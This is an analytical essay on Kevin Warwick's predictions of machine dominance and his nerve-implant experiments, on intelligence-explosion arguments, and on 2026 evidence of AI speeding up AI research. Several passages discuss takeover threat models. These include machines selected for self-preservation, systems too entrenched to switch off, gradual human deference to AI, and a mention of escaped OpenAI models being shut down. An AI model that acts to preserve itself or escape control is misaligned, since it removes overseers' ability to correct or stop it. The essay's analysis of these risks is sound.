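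An example in his own 1997 article also counts against him. He wrote that if someone were born with a thousand times the normal human brain power, we could drop this superhuman into the Thames one night in concrete boots and all sleep soundly. If that is right, superior intelligence isn't enough for dominance. The superhuman is alone, has one body and needs other people to survive. A machine would be more dangerous because it could run in many places at once and control things that people need, so Warwick's claim about dependence matters much more to his forecast than his emphasis on intelligence suggests.

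His claim that there is no limit to what machines can do has held up better. It requires only that they outperform us, whether or not they are conscious or think as people do. Computers already calculated faster and remembered more than humans, and they could sense ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. Warwick added in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* that they could work in hundreds of dimensions, while humans can picture only three.

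Warwick's own robots were weak evidence for his forecast. The "Seven Dwarfs" were small wheeled machines with ultrasonic sensors that learned to move around a pen without hitting the walls. In one demonstration, a robot in Reading that had learned to do this trained another in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Warwick took this as proof that robots can do more than people program them to do. That was true in a very small way, though people had still chosen the task. Andrew thought Warwick underestimated how much less flexible machines were than living things. That gap has narrowed greatly since 1999, but not because of robots like Warwick's.

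Warwick gave two examples of why it would be hard to switch machines off. A country at war that turned off its automated defences would be helpless against an enemy that left its own running. He also argued that nobody could switch off the internet, because it is too big and people rely on it too much. The military example is stronger, since governments have cut off the internet inside their own borders, as Egypt's did for several days in 2011. Switching it off is therefore expensive rather than impossible, though the expense may be enough to stop people from doing it.

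Warwick later described a more gradual way for people to lose control to AI. He told BCS, the British professional body for computing, that if a powerful AI were about to do something people didn't want, they would probably allow it, because they would have come to defer to AI more and more without realising. People could lose control this way without a war or rebellion, even if they had a working off switch.

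None of this shows that machines would try to rule. John Durant, who reviewed Warwick's book for the *New Statesman* in 1997, thought Warwick was attributing human motives to them. Warwick had written that Deep Blue deliberately "let Kasparov win" their 1996 chess match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. Durant replied that "we use the machines; they don't use us", and that computers are expressions of human power.

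Warwick's Deep Blue remark is indefensible if he meant it seriously, but he has a better argument, based on selection. Among machines that modify themselves, any that happen to acquire a tendency to keep themselves running will be harder to switch off, so more of them will remain, even if nobody intends this. Andrew thought the danger was greatest in networks that trade on the stock market, which operate without human checks for the sake of speed, and he expected autonomous weapons to have self-preservation built in. But people also do some of the selecting, since they decide which systems to copy and mostly prefer obedient ones. Warwick's argument therefore depends on cases where human choice is too slow or too careless to matter.

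V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, writing in *Human Physiology* in 2000, judged Warwick's predictions of a machine rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They denied that humans and machines were rivals, calling machines "man-made human organs" that extend what people can do. They argued that designers would give AI systems human goals, that the occasional system that went wrong would be no worse than a human maniac, and that if some machines did rebel, people could use others against them.

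Andrew made much the same point about rebellion. He thought a takeover was rather less likely because a breakaway group of machines would face human brains working with loyal machines, not human brains alone. This is a serious problem for Warwick's argument, which repeatedly compares the machine with an unaided person.

The reply works only if the loyal machines are about as capable as the rebels and stay loyal. The comparison with maniacs is weak because maniacs are rare and act separately, while thousands of copies of one AI system could fail together because of a shared fault. People who need some machines to protect them from others have also become even more dependent on machines, as Warwick predicted. Andrew himself worried about disasters that could happen without a takeover, such as one caused by a hidden bug in a system that everyone has learned to trust.

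Durant also asked why Warwick carried on with his research if he believed his own forecast. In 1997 Warwick might have answered partly that he wanted rules, since the book proposed an urgent treaty to stop dangerous machines from proliferating. By 1999 he was telling Salon that machine intelligence had to be connected to the human brain somehow, and that it was "a race against time". Yet humans would have to become cyborgs only if a treaty would fail and loyal machines would not protect us, and neither is obvious.

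### The two implants

In August 1998 a doctor put a small glass capsule containing a radio identification chip under the skin of Warwick's upper left arm. Antennas around his department picked up the chip's signal and passed it to a computer, as he explained in *Cyborg 1.0* (Warwick), an article for *Wired*. The computer tracked him through the building, opened his laboratory door, switched on lights and said "Hello" at the main entrance. He had the chip removed after nine days, partly because he worried that the capsule might explode or move around his body.

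The BBC article wrongly says this chip was in his nervous system. It was not connected to any nerves and served only to identify him.

Critics pointed out that a smartcard could do the same. When Boran raised this in *Where man and machine will meet*, Warwick agreed, but said the point was that a signal from inside the body could make technology respond. A later device might react to the wearer's heart rate, for example. He also told Salon that after a few days he began to feel a strange closeness to the computer. Little can be concluded from his account, since he was the only subject and had been promoting the idea.

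The 2002 implant was far more ambitious. On 14 March, in a two-hour operation in Oxford, surgeons inserted an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve in Warwick's left arm. This nerve carries signals to and from the hand. The array was four millimetres square, with electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, and researchers could use 25 of them at a time. A computer could read the nerve's activity and send small currents into the nerve, which Warwick felt. He kept the array for about three months.

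For the best-known experiment, he went to Columbia University in New York, where the team connected the implant to the internet. When he closed his hand, a robot hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away, closed too. Sensors in its fingertips sent back signals, which the array turned into stimulation that let him sense how hard the robot was gripping. In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, he said that his brain signals had controlled the robot hand in real time. That is accurate, but the signals travelled down his arm in the usual way, and the electrodes detected them there rather than in his brain.

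Another experiment gave him a new sense. The team fixed ultrasonic sensors, like the parking sensors on a car, to either side of a baseball cap. As he approached an object, the sensors triggered pulses in his nerve through separate electrodes for left and right. Warwick needed six weeks to learn to recognise electrical pulses reliably. After that, he told Boran, he could soon judge his distance from objects while blindfolded.

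In June 2002 Warwick's wife, Irena, had electrodes implanted in her arm as well. When she moved her hand, a computer detected the nerve signal and sent a pulse to his nerve. Three movements produced three pulses, he told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. They also sent signals the other way, a few minutes apart. This was the first direct electronic communication between two human nervous systems, but it was extremely limited, because he could learn from each pulse only that she had moved.

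Warwick also used his nerve signals to drive a wheelchair and change the colour of a piece of jewellery. Tests of his hand found no measurable harm. This was a real achievement for a healthy volunteer in 2002. But he was the lead researcher and, in all but one experiment, the only subject, so the results show that such things can be done but are little evidence of how well they would work for other people.

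### From pulses to telepathy

Warwick had hoped for much more. Before the operation, he talked of recording the nerve signals that accompanied happiness or sexual arousal, then playing them back to relive the feeling or sending them to his wife. Afterwards, he said that improved memory, thinking in many dimensions and communication by thought alone were realistic possibilities.

The literary scholar Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, accepted that the research might help disabled people, but objected that the "rather mundane results" fell far short of the dreams Warwick built on them. He could not see how one gets from a sonar cap to a better memory, or from a rudimentary Morse code to telepathy. He also argued that Warwick's hopes helped create some of the results. Warwick shouted with excitement when the first pulse arrived from Irena, and described it as a "deliciously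 sexy charge". Irena was in pain at the time, and Warwick, by his own account, could not be sure that she was moving her hand.

Otto is right about this, because the median nerve mainly carries movement and touch signals for part of the arm and hand, not memories or thoughts. Even a perfect implant there could not have tested most of the abilities that Warwick later predicted. The ultrasonic sense is Warwick's best evidence for enhancement, because it gave a healthy adult a usable channel of information that humans don't normally have. But a buzzer held against the skin could convey the same distances without surgery, so the smartcard objection applies here too.

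Warwick argued that because communication is an important part of human intelligence, anyone with an implant for brain-to-brain communication would "surely" become considerably more intelligent. But a faster connection helps only if the brain can interpret the signals it receives, and Warwick's brain needed six weeks to recognise simple pulses.

It is also unclear why the technology should be inside the body. Otto drew on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued that human minds have always included their tools, and that what matters is how closely people work with them. If Clark is right, people were cyborgs thousands of years before Warwick. More importantly for his forecast, people might join forces with machines simply by using them well.

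### "Some sort of subspecies"

Warwick told Scientific American that people who refuse implants would be "some sort of subspecies", in the position that cows are in now. In *Upgrading Humans Via Implants* (Warwick, 2008), he asked what would be wrong with leaving humans behind in this way, and whether people whose brains were part machine would still hold human moral values. He later gave a partial answer, telling Boran that cyborgs would have made such a leap in intellectual performance that they would have no reason to listen to ordinary humans. He said this could split society.

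"Subspecies" is biologically wrong. Members of a subspecies pass on their differences to their offspring, but a cyborg's child would be born an ordinary human and would need an operation. "Caste" would be a better word, because membership would depend on who could afford the surgery and who was allowed to have it. That makes the outcome partly a political choice, which the comparison with cows obscures.

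The claim also undermines the case for becoming cyborgs. Warwick recommends implants because he fears that more intelligent beings will treat humans as humans treat farm animals. If cyborgs would do the same, people without implants would just be ruled by cyborgs instead of machines. Warwick's plan would save the people who joined early, but it would save humanity as a whole only if nearly everyone could join, or if cyborgs kept enough of their old values to care about those who couldn't.

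### His predictions in 2026

Warwick's medical predictions have been his most accurate. In 2006 researchers reported that a paralysed man had moved a cursor and a prosthetic arm using a brain implant with the same kind of electrode array as Warwick's. Warwick had also told Discover magazine that chips in the brain would monitor and correct errant nerve signals, and doctors now use such implants to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease.

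Warwick's predictions about healthy people have mostly failed so far. He expected implanted chips to replace keyboards and remote controls, people to learn a foreign language by doing little more than buying the right chip, and sending thoughts to one another to be as easy as making a telephone call. None of this has happened. He also hoped to have a sensor in his own brain by 2015, but he did not get one by then. Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, had warned in Scientific American that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to operate without a medical reason.

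Robots did not match human intelligence by 2007, although the publisher had suggested they might. The date range Warwick gave Salon has three years left, so his forecast is still open if he meant human-level AI. If he meant raw computing power, he was too cautious, because in 2011 the K computer reached Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

OpenAI shut down its escaped models in July 2026, which is some evidence against the idea of a machine that nobody can switch off. It is much weaker evidence against the gradual deference to machines that Warwick described to BCS, because that would not begin with an escape.

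## Can AI speed up its own improvement?

The main argument for a rapid transition is Good's, that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out as numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which makes it easier to see where it could fail:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
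2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows from Chalmers's premises that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human's as that human's is beyond a mouse's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. A treaty that halted AI research would be a defeater, so it would not refute the premises.

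Chalmers supported the first premise partly by pointing to evolution. A blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether the method they use can also produce much greater intelligence. Chalmers called such a method "extendible". A company that reached human level by training a neural network could probably go further by training a larger network for longer, whereas parents who have a clever child cannot use the same method to have a far cleverer one.

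The third premise is the most vulnerable. It requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% better than itself, the machines will eventually surpass any given level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21% better than the first one.

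Chalmers also used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect nothing dramatic by 2050. To get a date from his argument, we need to know how fast the self-improvement loop would run.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard model of research that answers this, given two numbers. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given computer can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then

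growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ says how much faster progress becomes when effort rises. If λ were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the speed, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β says how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces progress 2^β times more slowly.

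While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more and better researchers. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It then rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If λ − β is 0.3, each doubling makes growth 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.812 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 12/(1 − 0.812), or about 64 months. If λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the tenth alone takes about 78 months.

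| Time in months | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
| All ten doublings | 56 | 120 | 363 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. That takes less than five years in the accelerating case and thirty in the fading one, even though both start from the same point and the difference in their exponents is fairly small. In practice, the accelerating series would end before the calculated 64 months, when the software approached the best that anyone could run on the available chips. Even in the fading case, a thousandfold improvement over thirty years would be remarkable.

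Researchers who estimate these exponents usually report the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop speeds up if this ratio is above 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, about 1.4 for computer vision and about 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, but only about 20% likely that it would produce more than ten.

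These estimates lean slightly towards an explosion but do not establish one, since much of the range lies below 1. The historical data also come from decades in which computers became far more powerful, so some of the apparent return to researchers' effort may be due to better hardware.

### The complexity brake and Walsh's six arguments

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that research runs into a "complexity brake". As scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay AI for a long time because they thought its builders would first need a detailed scientific account of human thought.

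Allen and Greaves were wrong about that last point, as Kurzweil was, because neural networks became capable without anyone understanding the brain. But the complexity brake is real, and the growth model represents it as β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers rose to match. A complexity brake makes progress harder, but progress slows only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. Allen and Greaves had no reason to consider that software companies could increase that effort by copying AI workers.

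Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against a singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), and Yampolskiy answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018). They disagree less than the titles suggest, since both think a singularity is possible but not certain. Yampolskiy considers it more likely than Walsh does.

Walsh argued that faster hardware does not make a machine intelligent, because a dog whose brain ran a million times faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that speed and intelligence are not so separate, and the history of neural networks supports him, since they did not work well until computers were fast enough. In any case, the self-improvement loop starts with a system that can already do AI research, and speeding up that system would get more research done.

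Walsh also objected that believers treat human intelligence as a tipping point, when our place on the scale isn't special. Yampolskiy answers that our level matters because humans currently design AI. This seems right, although the relevant measure is skill at AI research rather than intelligence in general.

Walsh's most interesting argument separates being good at a task from being good at improving. A program that learned to play Go better than any human did not also learn to design better learning programs. Yampolskiy pointed to software that already helped to improve other software. Walsh had the stronger argument in 2017 because those examples were so modest, but recent ones are less so. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* noted that inventing algorithms had seemed one of the jobs in an AI laboratory that was safer from automation until Google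 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started doing it. OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of running its products by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Both systems improved parts of the process, but neither produced its own successor.

Walsh's fourth argument, diminishing returns, describes the same effect as β. Yampolskiy reasonably replied that returns can diminish without running out. Walsh's fifth argument was that intelligence may have limits, as speed does in physics. That is possible, but Yampolskiy saw no reason to think the limit is close to human intelligence.

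Walsh's last argument came from the theory of computation. The difficulty of some problems doubles with each item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Yampolskiy replied that a machine need not solve such problems perfectly to outdo people, who can't solve them perfectly either. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which strengthens Walsh's argument. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems known. But this result concerns the worst cases, and nobody has shown that improving AI is one of them.

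### Experiments need computers

A more serious objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and even a laboratory with a million tireless researchers would have a limited number of chips.

The growth model can include scarce computing power. Suppose research effort combines labour L and experimental computing power C as R = L^0.55 × C^0.45, with weights that Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, took from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt. If AI supplies the labour but the number of chips stays fixed, R rises only with A^0.55. The loop then speeds up only if 0.55λ exceeds β, so λ/β must be above about 1.8 rather than 1. Forethought's middle value of 1.2 passes the original threshold but not this one, so on these assumptions the loop would probably fade rather than speed up.

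The weights are guesses. Two good replies are that better software lets researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips, and that better judgement lets them skip experiments that would have failed. Kwa also estimated that computing power was tripling each year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 1.6 annually. While that growth continued, software progress would settle at a steady rate instead of fading out. That rate would depend partly on how fast people can build chips and data centres, and it would be rapid but not explosive.

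According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks computing power could matter more as other constraints fall away. It also expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Until recently, this debate had very little data from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence so far. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, spending and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's AI.

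Their measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR plotted the index scores of Anthropic's models by date and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The calculation included unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

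The estimate depends somewhat on the method. Other reasonable choices gave METR an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's early models scored unusually low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It applied that judgement only to well-specified tasks, because benchmarks favour work that a program can mark.

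An AI company can make faster progress without its AI causing the speed-up. For example, Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three out of four measures of AI ability, apparently because developers had begun training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. This new method could have produced the same jump even if humans had written all the code.

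METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who build mathematical forecasts of AI progress at the AI Futures Project, used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

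There are some public reasons to attribute the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started increasing its training computing power any faster than before. Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. But according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This does not flatly contradict METR's finding, because training computing power is only one of those inputs.

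Readers can't settle the matter for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. That reason is sensible, but the public still has to take the 80% on trust, and the evidence for the doubling is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

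Anthropic promises in its safety policy to take stronger precautions once AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, the company said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

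### What a doubling requires of the researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Better models come from more computing power for training and from better software. AI has sped up only the software, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra arrived at a labour speed-up of about ten times, which she compared to giving every researcher ten days for each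 day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, where those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa recalled a 2025 METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

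People find output harder to imagine than a feeling of speed, so Kwa started from the amount of code produced instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in its early years. Coding is only part of research. If it used to take up half of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a research speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

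Kwa's answer stays within 3% of 2.8 across plausible assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of researchers' other work. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much, but they wrote eight times as much. If code could easily replace other work, they would have switched to writing it nearly full-time, and would then have needed a smaller gain per hour to write eight times as much.

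The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the amount of code, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. When he allowed for the longer programs and assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, his estimate fell to roughly two.

Kwa's figures are for the spring of 2026, while Cotra's are for the autumn, after stronger models arrived. Even so, a rise from below three to ten in about half a year would be extraordinary. AI may have begun to help a great deal with work other than coding, which Kwa's estimate leaves out. If not, Cotra's figure is too high, and something besides AI explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

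OpenAI's figures give some evidence of whether other companies see the same thing. Its internal version of the Epoch AI index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The overlap between the two periods hides some of any acceleration, but OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher than Epoch AI's estimate, far short of double.

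An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep increasing, so a single doubling is not enough. METR said its estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

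### Long tasks on tests, short tasks at work

METR also produces the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. This measure, called the "time horizon", is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can handle has lately doubled about every four months, and that its own models went from 90-minute tasks to 12- to 16-hour tasks in a year, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems*.

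These are mostly test problems with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate how agents perform inside the companies. They succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict tasks more than thirty times longer.

His comparison is a useful caution against reading "16 hours" as a description of ordinary office work. It matters less for the feedback loop, because 80% is an arbitrary standard. A researcher who can quickly spot failed attempts will use an agent that fails half the time.

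OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete with a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

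Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Researchers typically said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Those trades were hypothetical, so the daily spending is stronger evidence of how much researchers value the agents.

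### Judgement, and the proofs of autumn 2026

People still decide what to investigate. People at Anthropic told METR that research there is speeding up mainly because AI assists people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. At OpenAI, agents rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of the year. Anthropic says of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". So AI research still needs humans, and nobody has passed the research test.

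OpenAI's researchers think their agents still lack judgement. They believe people are better at picking promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Poor judgement of quality is especially harmful in a closed loop, because a system that mistakes a mediocre idea for a good one will build the next system on it, and errors could accumulate with no human to correct them. But the researchers were comparing AI with themselves, so they may have rated the humans too highly.

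Mathematics from the same months points the other way. The Tribune reported that by September an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P versus NP and open since the late 1970s. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that OpenAI's proof of it used a completely new construction.

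These proofs show that AI can do more than rearrange what people have already thought of. But AI research lacks two features of this work. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems and stated them exactly. A program such as Lean can also check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and get immediate confirmation when one works. No program can determine whether a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times larger, so someone has to pay to train that model and find out.

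Easy checking is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents were worst at code for running models, which is also fairly easy to test. The mathematics also drew on human work. In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The outside experts who accepted the proof complained that it had not properly credited the human work it rested on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

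AI's weakness in judgement matters more if it affects more of the work. If choosing questions and judging results used to take a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast. Cotra's estimate would put Anthropic at that limit already. So if she is right, either judgement takes less time than that or AI has begun to help with it.

There are signs of the latter at OpenAI. The company's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited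 Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, and some complained that the agents lacked taste and produced "AI slop". One researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

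## What could delay a transition past 2050

Even if AI research speeds up a great deal, other work may not. People would still have to test the drugs that AI designs, build the power stations that AI runs on, and change how hospitals, banks and governments work. If human-level AI arrived around 2030, as Kurzweil and Hassabis expect, these obstacles would have to delay a transition by about twenty years to push it past 2050. Delays that happen at the same time don't add up. If a transformer takes four years to arrive and a gas turbine takes three, a company that orders both today will have both in four years.

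### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly but cannot help with the other 20. The project now takes 20 days, so it runs five times as fast, and further progress on the 80% cannot shorten it. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the general formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Making the 80% ten times as fast already makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to five.

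Still, with a fivefold speedup, an industry that would normally take thirty years to reorganise around a new technology would take six. So a bottleneck can rule out an overnight transformation but leave plenty of time for a slower one before 2050.

Software shows the effect clearly, because developers record every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how much difference AI tools made at each stage. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

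| Stage | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps in between, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, was 0.25. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits the result even if the other is unlimited. This limit disappears when σ is above 1.

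Output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work. If AI does an amount of work X, human work stays at 1, and the two have equal weight, output is (½X^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The table compares σ = 0.25 with σ = 1.25, the value Nordhaus (2017) used in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to illustrate how a whole economy could take off.

| AI's work grows | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 1.25 |
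|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.26 | 96 |

The 0.25 could change, though, because it comes from a period when people still reviewed most of the code. If AI takes over the reviewing, that step will no longer be a human bottleneck. Releases are also a crude measure, since a developer might put twice as many improvements into each one. But customers don't seem to have gained much so far. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied, and no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

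Clinical trials take years, even when AI speeds up drug discovery. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to discover drugs, took about eighteen months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and had the candidate by early 2021. The first patient in a final-stage trial did not receive the drug, rentosertib, until 9 September 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, testing will have taken about nine of the project's eleven years, and instant drug discovery would have saved only eighteen months.

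Doctors can't find out in a week what a drug does to someone's lungs over a year. AI could still help by picking candidates that fail less often, and companies could run many more trials at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Rentosertib's timetable makes the early end of that range look very optimistic for drugs not yet designed. But even at the old pace, a drug designed in 2035 could reach patients by the mid-2040s.

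### Could the economy grow explosively?

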